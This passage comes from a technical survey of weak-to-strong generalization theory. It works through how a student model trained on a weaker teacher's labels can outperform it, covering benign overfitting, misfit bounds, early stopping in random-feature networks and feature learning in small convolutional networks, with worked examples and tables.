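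If the strong ceiling is nearly perfect, the gap is approximately the student's test error. In general, the square root of the student's error is at most the square root of the gap plus the square root of the ceiling's error.

The formula explains why extra student features can help or harm. They may improve the ceiling, but they also enlarge the space onto which P_s projects, so more of the teacher's errors can carry over. The theorem covers only errors that come from the teacher's features. Errors from noise in the teacher's n clean labels disappear in the limit because the samples determine the principal weights almost exactly.

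### A condition for benign overfitting

The formula holds whether or not the student fits its labels exactly. Theorem 4.1 applies it to interpolating students under three further conditions:

- in the student's non-principal features, the inner products on the training inputs, divided by m, differ from γ_s·I by an amount negligible beside γ_s, and the explicit penalty β_s is also negligible beside γ_s;
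- the strong ceiling's test error approaches zero;
- the squared length in the main theorem is smaller than the teacher's test error by at least a constant Δ.

Xue and colleagues prove that the student's training error on the weak labels then approaches zero, while its test error is at least Δ below the teacher's, up to a vanishing term.

The condition on Δ nearly assumes the conclusion, since the main theorem already equates the squared length with the student's error when the ceiling is perfect. The new part is the condition on the non-principal features. Any features that meet it can absorb residuals, as the noise features do in the one-signal example.

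### The example in full

The earlier regression example with the disturbance ζ is one case of a more general one. The correct label, now written y, and ζ are independent normal variables of variance 1. The teacher's main feature is

q = √η·y + √(1−η)·ζ,

where η, between 0 and 1, is the share of the feature's variance that comes from the correct label. The student's main feature is y itself. Both models also have a very large number of low-variance noise features, which are independent of y and ζ.

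The teacher's best weight on q is the average product of q and y, which is √η. It therefore predicts

√η·q = ηy + √(η(1−η))·ζ,

and its error is

−(1−η)y + √(η(1−η))·ζ.

The mean square of this error is (1−η)² + η(1−η) = 1−η.

The student regresses these predictions on y. Since ζ is uncorrelated with y, the weight on y is η. The noise features fit the remaining √(η(1−η))·ζ, but only on training inputs, so on a new input the student predicts ηy, with a mean squared error of (1−η)². The error −(1−η)y therefore carries over to the student at test time, while the error √(η(1−η))·ζ does not.

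The matrix calculation gives the same result. Here P_w is approximately qqᵀ/m and P_s is approximately yyᵀ/m, where q, y and ζ are now vectors of m values. Multiplying y by I − P_w gives (1−η)y − √(η(1−η))·ζ. Multiplying that by P_s leaves (1−η)y, because y and ζ are nearly perpendicular.

Setting η = 0.6 gives the earlier errors of 0.4 for the teacher and 0.16 for the student. The student's error is lower because its predictions do not depend on ζ, but the teacher is still more accurate on some inputs. When y = 1, the student predicts 0.6 for either value of ζ. The teacher predicts 1.09 when ζ = 1, which is closer to the truth, and 0.11 when ζ = −1, which is further from it.

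The student's error is the square of the teacher's. The performance gap recovered is η(1−η)/(1−η) = η, so a better teacher also lets the student close a larger share of the gap.

If the student has both y and ζ as principal features, its best achievable performance is still perfect, but it can also express the teacher's entire error. It therefore copies all of that error and ends with an error of 0.4. This student has all the original student's principal features and more, yet it does not improve on its teacher, and additional weak labels would not help.

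### Errors that come from noisy clean labels

*Discrepancies are Virtue* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2025) studies the errors that vanish in Xue and colleagues' limit. Its teacher and student can both represent the task almost perfectly, and the teacher errs mainly because its n clean labels contain random noise of variance v. These errors count as variance because a different sample of noisy labels would have produced different mistakes.

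In their model, the teacher's features occupy only D_T dimensions and the student's only D_S, however many features there are in name. These are the intrinsic dimensions. A third number, D_∩, measures how far the two feature spaces overlap. It is the sum of the squared cosines of the angles between them, which is simply the number of shared dimensions when every direction is either shared or perpendicular to the other model's space. For Gaussian features, with m at least D_S and n greater than D_T + 1, Dong and colleagues derive

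teacher's variance = v·D_T / (n − D_T − 1)

student's variance = v/(n − D_T − 1) · [D_∩ + (D_S/m)(D_T − D_∩)].

Each of the teacher's dimensions contributes v/(n − D_T − 1) to its variance. In the shared dimensions, the student inherits all of this noise, and more weak labels do not reduce it. In the teacher's other dimensions, the noise is unrelated to the student's features, so the student is estimating D_S weights from m labels with effectively independent noise and keeps only D_S/m of it. Dong and colleagues give the example of identifying a car's make, where the student uses the logo and the teacher uses the car's overall design, so the teacher's mistakes about design act like random noise in the student's training labels.

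The paper's simulations use D_S = 100, D_T = 200 and v = 0.01, with an overlap of either 10 or 90. The table applies the paper's formulas to these values, with n = 401 clean labels and m = 10,000 weak ones.

| Variance of | Overlap 10 | Overlap 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher, 401 clean labels | 0.0100 | 0.0100 |
| Student, 10,000 weak labels | 0.0006 | 0.0046 |
| Student model, 401 clean labels | 0.0033 | 0.0033 |
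| Strong ceiling, 10,401 clean labels | 0.0001 | 0.0001 |

If only variance is counted, the student recovers about 95% of the performance gap with the small overlap and 55% with the large one. With an overlap of 90, training the student directly on the 401 clean labels would work better than training it on the teacher's labels. The simulations show the same pattern. When Dong and colleagues lowered the noise to 0.0004, about the size of the models' own approximation errors, the student could fail to beat its teacher. Averaging removes noise, but their analysis shows no comparable reduction in the error from what the teacher's features cannot represent.

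This result applies to students that do not interpolate the weak labels. When m exceeds D_S, the student has too few effective dimensions to fit arbitrary weak labels, so it leaves part of them unfitted. Dong and colleagues also measure error against the truth on the m inputs that the teacher labeled. An interpolating student matches its teacher on all of those inputs, so it cannot improve on the teacher by this measure, and the formula gives the teacher's variance when D_S equals m. Theorem 3.6 of Xue and colleagues connects the result to benign overfitting. They show that adding a very large number of low-variance noise features to low-dimensional ones preserves the split into principal and non-principal parts. A student can use the added features to fit the residuals that Dong and colleagues' student leaves, with little effect on its predictions for new inputs.

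### The misfit between student and teacher

Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, express the student's gain without describing the teacher's features at all. They define the misfit as the mean squared difference between the student's and the teacher's predictions over the whole population of inputs, and prove that

student's error ≤ teacher's error − misfit.

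The proof uses a version of Pythagoras' theorem. Suppose the student can fit any linear function of its features and has unlimited weak labels. It fits the function closest to the teacher's, so the difference between teacher and student is uncorrelated with every linear function of the student's features. If the correct function is also linear in those features, so is the difference between student and truth. The two differences are then perpendicular, so their squares add up to the teacher's squared error and the bound is an equality. If the student is instead limited to a convex set of functions that is not a linear space, the angle at the student's function, between the directions to the teacher and to the truth, is at least 90 degrees, which gives the inequality.

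In the example with η = 0.6, the misfit on new inputs is 0.24, the difference between 0.4 and 0.16. Because the student interpolates, its misfit on the training inputs is close to zero and does not measure the gain.

The argument requires that the student's features can represent the correct function. In the same example, a student whose only feature is unrelated to y and ζ predicts zero everywhere. The teacher's predictions have variance 0.6, so the misfit is 0.6, and the bound would put the student's error at 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2, but its actual error is 1. A large misfit can mean that the student has discarded the teacher's mistakes, or that it cannot reproduce the teacher's correct predictions.

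Charikar and colleagues relax the assumption in a second theorem. If the best function available to the student has error ε, the bound gains a term of order √ε. Finite samples add terms that shrink like m^(−1/4), one of which is multiplied by a measure of how rich the student's set of functions is. For linear functions this measure normally grows with the number of features, so the theorem guarantees little when d exceeds m.

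The exact balance appears in Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*. For a student that projects the teacher's function onto its own feature space,

gain = teacher's error outside the student's space − strong ceiling's error,

with both errors measured as mean squares. For the student with the useless feature, the gain is 0.4 − 1 = −0.6. When the student's features can represent the truth, the ceiling's error is zero and the gain equals the misfit.

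### Gains when both models have the same features

If teacher and student have identical features, D_∩, D_S and D_T are all equal, so Dong and colleagues' formula gives both models the same variance. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Zeinalpour and Najafi, 2026) shows that the student can still improve on such a teacher when the student has fewer weak labels than features. The teacher is the minimum-norm interpolator of n noisy ground-truth labels. The student uses the same d features and is the minimum-norm interpolator of the teacher's labels on m fresh inputs.

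When m is at least d, the student recovers the teacher's weights exactly, so it does no better than the teacher. When m is below d, the student's weights are the projection of the teacher's weights onto the span of the m training inputs. Averaged over samples, this projection retains a share of each eigenvector of the covariance matrix. The shares sum to m and are larger for directions with higher variance. The student therefore loses some of the teacher's signal and some of its error, and it does better than the teacher if the lost error matters more than the lost signal.

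Zeinalpour and Najafi calculate which effect is larger when the ith feature has variance i^(−α) and the true weights have the same typical size in every direction, in the limit of large d with n/d fixed below 1. If α is between 1 and 2, the student outperforms the teacher at every fixed ratio m/d below 1. If α is between 2 and about 2.41, it does so only when m exceeds a critical fraction of d. With α = 2.2, d = 400, n = 200 and noise variance 0.5, they predict a threshold of about 34 weak labels, and in their simulations the student overtakes the teacher at about 38. With noise variance 2, the simulated student outperforms the teacher with one or two weak labels, does worse with 3 to 29, and outperforms it again with more.

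Zeinalpour and Najafi add that no gain is possible without an explicit ridge penalty if all directions have the same variance. That is too strong. With unit variances, a direct calculation in their setting gives an average gain of

n(1 − m/d) · (v/(d − n − 1) − 1),

which is positive when the noise variance v exceeds d − n − 1. For d = 400 and n = 200 the threshold is 199, about half the variance of the correct outputs. Their statement holds when v stays fixed as d grows. With noisier labels, plain shrinking already improves a teacher that has overfitted its clean data.

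Since the two models are identical here, the result also shows a model improving by training on fresh data it labeled itself. Wu and Sahai conclude that this cannot happen in their classification setting, and the regression result is further reason to doubt that their conclusion holds generally. The result is consistent with the principle that a student repeats only the errors it can express. It shows that a small m limits what the student can express in practice, even if its features are the same as the teacher's.

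Zeinalpour and Najafi also analyze random-feature models without the nonlinear step. The inputs have p coordinates, and the correct function uses only the high-variance ones. The teacher has unlimited noise-free data, so its errors come solely from having few random features. The smaller of the number of weak labels, m, and the student's width, M_S, controls how much of the teacher's error the student filters out. For example, when p = 400 with 20 high-variance coordinates, the teacher has 16 features and the student has 320, their formulas show the student improving on its teacher with roughly 45 to 143 weak labels, or with more than about 649. Between those ranges it does worse than the teacher, especially near m = 320, where the number of labels equals the number of student features. In this setting the student also needs more features than the teacher to improve on it, so equal capacity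 is sufficient in their regression model but not in general.

### Estimating the relevant subspaces

The main objection to this account is that nobody observes the subspaces in its formulas. Xue and colleagues acknowledge that the principal part depends on the population covariance, which is unknown in practice. If researchers could choose the subspaces after seeing a student's results, they could explain almost any outcome.

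Xue and colleagues reply with an approximation that needs no labels. They apply principal component analysis to each model's features and keep the directions whose variance is at least a chosen fraction of the largest. They represent all forms of regularization, including early stopping, with a single number that the researcher also chooses. From the resulting matrices they compute the operator norm ‖P_s(I − P_w)‖, the largest factor by which this product can stretch a list of labels. Apart from a vanishing term, the gap to the strong ceiling is at most the square of this norm times the mean squared label. In their experiments with small transformers and language models, the norm correlated strongly with the student's error.

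This partly answers the objection, because a researcher can compute the norm from the features alone, without the task's labels, though the two adjustable numbers leave some freedom. The norm is also a worst case over all possible labels. In the example with η = 0.6, the bound is 0.4, which equals the teacher's error and so shows none of the student's gain. A tighter version with ‖P_s(I − P_w)P_s‖ gives the correct value of 0.16, although the two versions predicted about equally well in Xue and colleagues' experiments. Both are better suited to ranking teachers than to predicting the size of the improvement.

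Dong and colleagues' method for estimating overlap is less convincing. They set each model's intrinsic dimension, D_S or D_T, to the smallest number of directions that captures more than 99% of the variance. When the two models have different numbers of features, they match the two spaces with a random rotation before measuring the overlap. Averaged over rotations, the result is always D_S·D_T divided by the larger of the two feature counts, so it cannot show whether the models rely on the same aspects of the inputs. Xue and colleagues avoid this problem because the rows and columns of both their matrices correspond to the same m inputs.

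Li and Cai show that knowing both feature spaces perfectly is not always enough to determine the gain. They first show that a teacher's accuracy does not determine how useful it is to a particular student. In their two cases, the teachers have the same average squared error, 5, and the same error spectrum, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other, depending on whether the largest error direction lies outside the student's feature space.

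Their second example shows that unlabeled data may not be enough to determine whether training the student was worthwhile. Let u, z and v be independent variables equal to +1 or −1 (v is no longer the noise variance). The student's space consists of u and z, and the teacher predicts 2u + z + v, so the trained student predicts 2u + z. If the correct function is u/2 + v, the teacher's squared error is 3.25 and the student's is 4.25. If the correct function is −u/2 − v, the errors are 11.25 and 8.25. The inputs and both models' predictions are identical in the two cases, so no amount of unlabeled data can distinguish them.

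Charikar and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the student's features can represent the correct function, which they cannot do in Li and Cai's example because they lack v. Under this assumption, the gain equals the misfit, which can be measured on unlabeled data. Li and Cai prove that even then, unlabeled data may not be enough to determine which of several teachers is best for the student.

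Researchers can settle these questions with a modest number of clean labels. Li and Cai consider a researcher who may average the predictions of J candidate teachers with any weights that sum to 1. They prove that choosing the weights with N clean labels adds an expected error of at most (J − 1)/N times a bound on the mean squared label. This limit on the added error does not depend on the number of student features. The proof assumes that the trained students and the averages of their predictions are known exactly, though Li and Cai extend the analysis to ridge students trained on finite samples. They assume squared error and the same linear learning rule for every teacher's labels, and all their experiments use synthetic data.

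## The view that the student must stop training early

In the last two accounts, the student either has too few weak labels to learn the teacher's errors or lacks the features to express them. A student with neither limitation imitates its teacher if it trains to completion. It can improve on the teacher only if it learns the correct part of the labels faster than the errors, and stops training before it learns the errors too.

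### A narrow teacher and a wide student

*Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* (Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) shows that a student can outperform its teacher when both are random-feature models that differ only in width. The teacher has M_T random features. Its output weights minimize the squared error over the whole population of inputs, as if it had unlimited clean labels, so all its errors come from having too few features. The much wider student starts with output weights of zero and trains on the teacher's predictions, again over the whole population. Weak-to-strong generalization therefore does not require a large pretrained model, since a difference in size can be enough.

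A narrow teacher can only add up M_T random features, each of which is a fixed mixture of many simpler functions of the input. It cannot reproduce the correct function without also including some of the other functions in these mixtures. Its predictions are therefore a shrunken copy of the correct function plus many small unwanted components.

The student trains by gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Its behavior is simplest when it is infinitely wide. Let u be the random first-layer weights of one feature and σ the nonlinear function. The average of σ(u·x)σ(u·x′) over all possible u is a function of two inputs, called the kernel. Its eigenfunctions e₁, e₂, … are uncorrelated functions of the input, each with mean square 1, and its eigenvalues ψ₁ ≥ ψ₂ ≥ … measure how strongly the random features express them. If the teacher's predictions have coefficient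 gᵢ on eᵢ, the student's prediction after training for time t is

Σ (1 − e^(−ψᵢt)) gᵢ eᵢ(x).

The student thus learns each of the teacher's components at a speed set by that component's eigenvalue. By time 5/ψ, it has learned more than 99% of a component with eigenvalue ψ, but only about 5% of one whose eigenvalue is 100 times smaller. Early stopping helps if the components of the correct function have large eigenvalues and the unwanted components have small ones.

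### Upper and lower bounds on the gain

L_T and L_S denote the mean squared errors of the teacher and student, with the correct function scaled to have mean square 1. For networks with the ReLU nonlinearity, max(0, z), and inputs of fixed dimension, Medvedev and colleagues prove that if the student stops training at a suitable time, L_S is at most a constant times L_T^1.49. Without the nonlinearity, they obtain an exponent of 2. If the constants were 1 and the teacher's error were 0.01, the student's error would be at most about 0.001 in the first case and 0.0001 in the second.

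Their general bound for ReLU networks has three parts, which show what the choice of stopping time has to balance:

- the part of the correct function that the student has not learned yet, which falls exponentially with training time;
- the unwanted components that it has already learned, which grow with the square of training time;
- a cost from chance overlaps among the teacher's random features, which does not depend on training time.

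The simulated students did better than the bound for ReLU networks guarantees. With 32-dimensional inputs, Medvedev and colleagues fitted the curve L_S = 1.18 · L_T^1.85 to their ReLU networks and L_S = 1.12 · L_T^2.03 to their linear networks. By these fits, a teacher with an error of 0.1 would have a ReLU student with an error of about 0.017 or a linear student with an error of about 0.010.

The exponent of 2.03 cannot hold for arbitrarily small errors, because Medvedev and colleagues also prove that the student's error is at least ¾ of L_T², whenever it stops. A short geometric argument gives this constant. Treat functions as vectors whose squared length is their mean square. Let y be the correct function, with length 1, and let g be the teacher's predictions and s the student's. The teacher minimizes its squared error, so that error is perpendicular to its own predictions, which gives

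g·y = |g|² = 1 − L_T.

The student multiplies each component of g by a factor between 0 and 1. Squaring such a factor never makes it larger, so |s|² ≤ s·g. Every s that satisfies this inequality lies in a ball centered at g/2 with radius |g|/2. The distance from y to the center is √(1 + 3L_T)/2 and the radius is √(1 − L_T)/2, so the student can get no closer to y than the difference between them:

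L_S ≥ ¼ · (√(1 + 3L_T) − √(1 − L_T))².

For small L_T, the right-hand side is close to L_T². Its ratio to L_T² is lowest at L_T = 2/3, where it equals ¾.

The limit also applies to a chain of infinitely wide students in which each learns from the one before. Every student multiplies the components by factors between 0 and 1, so the chain as a whole does too. However, the argument requires a teacher trained to its optimum. Suppose the correct function is a single eigenfunction and the teacher's predictions are twice the correct values. The teacher's error is 1, but a student that stops training when its predictions are half the teacher's has no error.

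An infinitely wide student trained on true labels would eventually make no errors, so the strong ceiling's error is zero and the performance gap recovered is 1 − L_S/L_T. If the teacher's error is 0.1, the bound implies that the student's error is at least 0.0092, so the student can recover at most about 91% of the gap.

### The error as a function of training time

The proven exponent of 1.49 for ReLU networks is below the limit of 2. Oliveira and Paquette (2026) argue in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* that students can reach the limit. They use the same two-stage procedure with an infinitely wide student and derive deterministic equivalents, which are non-random formulas that the errors should approach as the models grow.

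Both formulas depend on a number ν, which the teacher's width determines through the equation

ψ₁/(ψ₁ + ν) + ψ₂/(ψ₂ + ν) + … = M_T.

Each term is close to 1 if its eigenvalue is far above ν and close to 0 if it is far below. About M_T eigenvalues therefore lie above ν, which marks the edge of the teacher's capacity, and a wider teacher has a smaller ν. If the correct function has coefficients b₁, b₂, … on the eigenfunctions, with squares that add up to 1, the teacher's error is

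L_T = Σ bᵢ² · ν/(ψᵢ + ν).

This has the form of a ridge regression error with penalty ν. The penalty comes entirely from the teacher's limited width, since the teacher has unlimited clean data and no explicit regularization.

The student's error is the sum of a squared bias B(t) and a variance V(t). Here the variance comes from the teacher's random features: another draw of the same number of features would produce different unwanted components. The bias is the error that remains after averaging over such draws. The formulas are

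B(t) = Σ bᵢ² · [(ν + ψᵢe^(−ψᵢt)) / (ψᵢ + ν)]²

V(t) = h(t) · Σ bᵢ² · νψᵢ/(ψᵢ + ν)².

The factor h(t) is the share of the teacher's variance that the student has learned by time t. It is a weighted average of (1 − e^(−ψᵢt))² over all directions, with weights proportional to ψᵢ/(ψᵢ + ν)². The weights are largest for eigenvalues near ν, and much of the variance therefore lies near the edge of the teacher's capacity.

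As training continues, the exponentials shrink, so the bias falls and the variance rises. At time zero the student predicts nothing and its error is 1. At infinite time h is 1, and the two parts add up to

Σ bᵢ² · (ν² + νψᵢ)/(ψᵢ + ν)² = Σ bᵢ² · ν/(ψᵢ + ν),

which is the teacher's error.

### An example with one signal direction

Suppose the correct function is a single eigenfunction with eigenvalue ψ = 1, and 1,000 other directions have eigenvalue 0.05. A teacher with about 311 random features has ν = 1/9, so its error is (1/9)/(1 + 1/9) = 0.1. Its predictions are 0.9 times the correct function plus unwanted components. The missing tenth of the signal adds 0.1² = 0.01 to the error, and the total mean square of the unwanted components adds the other 0.09.

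For the student, the formulas reduce to

B(t) = (0.1 + 0.9e^(−t))²

V(t) = 0.09 · h(t), with h(t) ≈ (1 − e^(−0.05t))².

The squared bias therefore cannot fall below 0.01, nor can the variance exceed 0.09. At t = 5, the exponential e^(−5) is 0.0067, so the squared bias is about 0.011. The student has learned about 5% of the variance by then, which adds a little over 0.004. Its total error is about 0.016, less than a sixth of the teacher's. The table shows the student's progress through training, with each entry rounded separately.

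| Training time t | Squared bias | Variance | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.0492 | 0.0008 | 0.0500 |
| 5 | 0.0112 | 0.0044 | 0.0157 |
| 10 | 0.0100 | 0.0139 | 0.0239 |
| 20 | 0.0100 | 0.0360 | 0.0460 |
| 50 | 0.0100 | 0.0758 | 0.0858 |
| no stopping | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.1000 |

The best stopping time is only roughly where bias and variance are equal, which is where Oliveira and Paquette place it. Here the two curves cross at about t = 8, where the student's error is 0.020, but the lowest error is 0.016, at just under t = 5. Stopping at the crossing gives at most twice the lowest possible error, because the bias is at least as large at any earlier time as at the crossing, and the variance is at least as large at any later time.

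The teacher's predictions split in the same way as in the regression example by Xue and colleagues with η = 0.9, where an interpolating student reaches (1 − η)² = 0.01. Unlike that student, this one has all the features needed to fit the unwanted part of the predictions, and only early stopping prevents it from doing so.

### Why the gain is at most quadratic

The formulas give a shorter proof that the student's error is at least the square of the teacher's. Leaving out the variance and the exponential in the bias can only lower the student's error, so

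L_S ≥ Σ bᵢ² · [ν/(ψᵢ + ν)]².

Since the bᵢ² add up to 1, the right-hand side is a weighted average of squares. An average of squares is at least the square of the average, and the average of ν/(ψᵢ + ν) with these weights is L_T. Therefore L_S ≥ L_T². Oliveira and Paquette's result holds for any activation and any correct function to which the formulas apply. Its constant is 1 instead of ¾ because the result concerns the deterministic equivalent, while Medvedev and colleagues' bound covers every draw of the teacher's features.

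In the example with one signal direction, the floor of 0.01 arises only because the student learns 0.9 times the correct function. Multiplying its predictions by 1/0.9 would remove the remaining bias, and a few clean labels would be enough to estimate that factor. Because shrinkage does not affect classification, this limit on squared error does not contradict Wu and Sahai's result for teachers barely better than chance.

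### Teacher width and stopping time

Oliveira and Paquette study when a student can reach the quadratic limit, using ReLU networks whose inputs are spread evenly over a sphere in p dimensions. Functions on a sphere can be written as sums of spherical harmonics, which are polynomials grouped by degree. Degree 1 contains the linear functions, and degree 2 contains functions such as the product of two coordinates. There are about p^k harmonics of degree k, each with a kernel eigenvalue σ_k² of order p^(−k−1). A student therefore takes about p times as long to learn each additional degree.

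Let the teacher's width be M_T = p^α, and let the correct function be a harmonic of degree k₀. Then ν is of order p^(−α−1), so the teacher learns the degrees below α and little of those above it. Its error stays of order 1 if α is at most k₀, and otherwise falls like p^(−(α−k₀)). Oliveira and Paquette prove that for α above k₀, the formula for the student's error reaches the order of L_T² at time

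T = (log M_T + log(1/L_T)) / σ²_{k₀}.

At that time, the fraction of the signal still to be learned is L_T/M_T, which is negligible.

They then vary the stopping time by replacing the degree k₀ in σ²_{k₀} with another degree γ. A student that stops at the resulting time has learned the teacher's components up to degree γ and very little beyond. The table shows the possible outcomes, with an example in which the target is quadratic (k₀ = 2), the teacher has width p⁵, and the teacher's error is of order p⁻³.

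| Teacher width and stopping degree | Order of the student's error | Example with α = 5 and k₀ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| α ≤ k₀, any γ | 1, as for the teacher | does not apply |
| α > k₀, γ < k₀ | 1, worse than the teacher | stopping at degree 1: 1 |
| k₀ ≤ γ < (α + k₀)/2 | L_T² | stopping at degree 2: p⁻⁶ |
| (α + k₀)/2 < γ < α | L_T^ρ, with ρ between 1 and 2 | stopping at degree 4: p⁻⁵ |
| α > k₀, γ ≥ α | L_T | stopping at degree 6: p⁻³ |

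The exponent in the fourth row is

ρ = (3α − k₀ − 2γ)/(α − k₀).

The case for stopping early comes from the variance. By the time the student has learned degree γ, it has picked up a fraction of about p^(−2(α−γ)) of the teacher's variance. This matters little while the resulting variance is below the squared bias, which has already reached its floor of order L_T². The two are of the same order at γ = (α + k₀)/2, up to a possible factor of (log p)². Training beyond that point shrinks the student's gain, which disappears once the student has learned the degrees near α, where most of the teacher's error lies.

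The student can therefore train well past the ideal time when the teacher is much wider than the target requires. In the example, it reaches the quadratic gain after a time of order p³ log p and keeps it until about p^4.5. Choosing a time in this range is still a practical problem, because the formula for T uses the degree of the correct function and the teacher's error, and neither is known from the weak labels. A validation set with clean labels would solve this problem.

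For a target of degree k₀ and inputs of dimension p, the bound by Medvedev and colleagues guarantees an improvement only if the teacher's width exceeds about p^(2k₀), whereas Oliveira and Paquette predict one for any width of order p^α with α above k₀. With 28 input dimensions and a quadratic target, p^(2k₀) is about 615,000 features and p^k₀ is only 784. Oliveira and Paquette also calculate that the earlier bound never gives an exponent above 5/3 in this setting, and that its exponent approaches 3/2 as α grows, in line with the published 1.49. However, the earlier bound applies to actual random networks, and it covers inputs of fixed dimension with an ever wider teacher, a case the newer analysis doesn't cover.

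Other activations give the same quadratic gain but change which functions the networks can learn. The ReLU networks here have no bias terms, so they express only degree 1 and even degrees, while tanh networks express only odd degrees.

### Correct functions with several components

When the correct function combines harmonics of several degrees, there may be no single stopping time that suits them all. The student is still certain to improve on the teacher if the teacher is wide enough. Let k₀ now be the highest degree in the correct function, and suppose it is below α. Oliveira and Paquette prove that, for any mixture of harmonics, a student that stops at a degree of at least k₀ but below α has an error of at most order p^(−(α−k₀)) · L_T.

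But the gain need not be quadratic. Suppose the teacher has width p⁵ and the correct function is almost entirely of degree 2, with a fraction of order p⁻⁵ of its mean square in degree 4. The teacher can learn both components. Its error is of order p⁻³ and comes almost entirely from the degree-2 component, so a quadratic gain would reduce the student's error to order p⁻⁶.

To get its error below order p⁻⁵, the student would have to learn the small degree-4 component, since leaving it out adds an error of that order. Learning degree 4 takes a time of order p⁵. By then the student has also learned the unwanted degree-4 components that the teacher produced while fitting the degree-2 part. These make up a share of about p⁻² of the teacher's variance, so they add an error of order p⁻³ · p⁻² = p⁻⁵. The student therefore has an error of about p⁻⁵ whether it stops early or late, and its best possible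 error is of order L_T^(5/3). With either component alone, a quadratic gain would have been possible.

The student gains much less if the correct function has a component beyond the teacher's capacity. Suppose the teacher's width is p³ and the degree-4 component accounts for c/p of the function's mean square, where c is a constant. The teacher learns the degree-2 component with an error of about a/p, where a is also constant, and misses nearly all of the degree-4 component, so its total error is about (a + c)/p. A student that stops training at the right time removes most of the degree-2 error, but it cannot learn a component that is almost absent from its labels, so its error stays near c/p. The student's error is therefore smaller than the teacher's by a factor of about (a + c)/c, which does not grow with p. If a and c are equal, the student only halves the teacher's error.

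The student in this case is wide enough to learn degree 4 from clean labels. The teacher's error still approaches zero as p grows, so a small teacher error does not guarantee a large gain. The type of error also matters, because early stopping can remove unwanted components but cannot restore missing ones.

Oliveira and Paquette disclose that they used language models to generate parts of the paper, including the proofs for these two mixtures. Readers can check the orders of magnitude by hand from the formulas for B(t) and V(t), as above.

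### The Gaussian universality assumption

Oliveira and Paquette prove their theorems about the deterministic equivalents, not about random ReLU networks. To apply the theorems to the networks, they assume that the ratio of each network's actual error to its deterministic equivalent approaches 1 as p grows. They call this assumption Gaussian universality and deterministic equivalence.

In the basis of eigenfunctions, each of the teacher's random features is a list of numbers, one for each harmonic. The derivation treats these numbers as independent Gaussian variables with the correct variances. The actual numbers are uncorrelated, but they are not independent because they all depend on the same p coordinates of u. Researchers have proved that this kind of replacement is accurate for several models trained in a single stage. A student trained on a fitted teacher's predictions is a harder case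 because the same random features affect both stages.

The assumption is demanding because the errors being approximated shrink to zero. When the formula gives a student error of order p⁻⁶, the approximation error must be smaller still. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Features Ridge Regression* (2026) has the closest rigorous result, a deterministic equivalent for students that use a ridge penalty instead of early stopping. According to Oliveira and Paquette, the error term in this result is additive, so the result ensures relative accuracy only where that term is much smaller than the student's error.

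For a degree-2 target and a teacher of width p³, Oliveira and Paquette compared the formula with randomly drawn teachers in 8, 16 and 28 dimensions and found close agreement throughout training. This numerical evidence is encouraging but limited, because the largest teachers had about 22,000 features and only eight were drawn at that size.

If the assumption failed, the claim that ReLU students reach the quadratic limit, the boundaries in the table and the exponents for mixed targets would all lose their support. The limit itself would still hold, up to the factor of ¾, because Medvedev and colleagues prove it without the assumption. Oliveira and Paquette also assume an infinitely wide student in all their results. They expect a sufficiently wide finite student to behave the same way, but they do not calculate how wide it has to be.

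## Students that learn their features during training

In the three accounts so far, training changes the weights on a student's features but not the features themselves. Fine-tuning a neural network usually changes both. Moniri and Hassani therefore argue that models with fixed features don't capture some of what a strong student can do. They point out that Burns and colleagues' language models improved more when fine-tuning updated the whole network than when it updated only a linear output layer.

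*From Linear to Nonlinear* (Oh, Song and Yun, 2025) analyzes a student that learns its features by gradient descent. The student is a small convolutional network, which applies the same lists of weights, called filters, to every patch of an input. It learns from a linear teacher and can pick up a pattern that the teacher cannot use.

### Inputs with an easy pattern, a hard pattern or both

Each input has three patches in random order, each a vector with d entries. Two patches contain patterns related to the label, like the face and tail in a photograph of a dog. The third contains only Gaussian noise with variance σ² per entry, like the grass in the background.

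For an input with label y = ±1, the easy pattern is a fixed vector μ_y. The hard pattern is +ν_y or −ν_y with equal probability, where ν_y is also a fixed vector. The pattern vectors are perpendicular to one another and to the noise, and their lengths ‖μ‖ and ‖ν‖ do not depend on the label.

| Type of input | Share of inputs | Pattern patches | Teacher's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy-only | p_e | μ_y twice | almost all correct |
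| Both-pattern | p_b | μ_y once, ±ν_y once | almost all correct |
| Hard-only | p_h | ±ν_y twice | half wrong |

The teacher applies a single filter to all three patches and adds up the results. If a hard-only input contains +ν_y and −ν_y, the two patterns cancel and the noise determines the teacher's label. If the two signs agree, reversing both patterns and the noise gives an equally likely input with the same correct label but the opposite score. Every linear teacher is therefore wrong on half of the hard-only inputs, however many clean labels it has. Oh and colleagues prove that a teacher trained on enough clean labels makes almost no other mistakes, so its total error is about p_h/2.

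The student has two groups of filters, one for each label. It applies every filter to every patch, replaces negative results with zero (the ReLU nonlinearity) and compares the two groups' averages. Two filters per group would be enough for perfect accuracy, with μ_y + ν_y detecting the hard pattern when its sign is positive and μ_y − ν_y when its sign is negative. The filters start small and random, and training changes them while the output weights stay fixed, the reverse of a random-feature model.

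### How the student learns the hard pattern

At the start, some filters happen to point slightly toward +ν_y and others slightly toward −ν_y. Because of the ReLU, a patch changes only the filters that respond positively to it. Correctly labeled patches with +ν_y therefore strengthen the filters that point toward +ν_y, and those with −ν_y strengthen the filters that point toward −ν_y. The same two updates would cancel in the teacher's single filter.

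The student learns little from the hard-only inputs at this stage, because about half of their weak labels are wrong and the effects of the correct and incorrect labels nearly cancel. It learns more from the inputs with both patterns, because the teacher labels them correctly using the easy pattern and the student can associate those labels with the hard pattern too. The student can then recognize the hard pattern in new inputs that lack the easy one.

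Shin, Cooper and Sala (2024) introduced this idea in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Through the Data-Centric Lens*, where they call the share of inputs with both patterns the overlap density. They argue that the labels on inputs with only the hard pattern are too noisy to help, so the effective sample size for learning the hard pattern is the number of inputs with both.

### The threshold between benign and harmful overfitting

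Oh and colleagues first consider a data-scarce regime, in which the total strength of the easy pattern in the m training inputs, m(2p_e + p_b)‖μ‖², is much smaller than the typical squared length of one noise patch, σ²d. In this regime, the student fits each weak label mainly by memorizing that input's noise.

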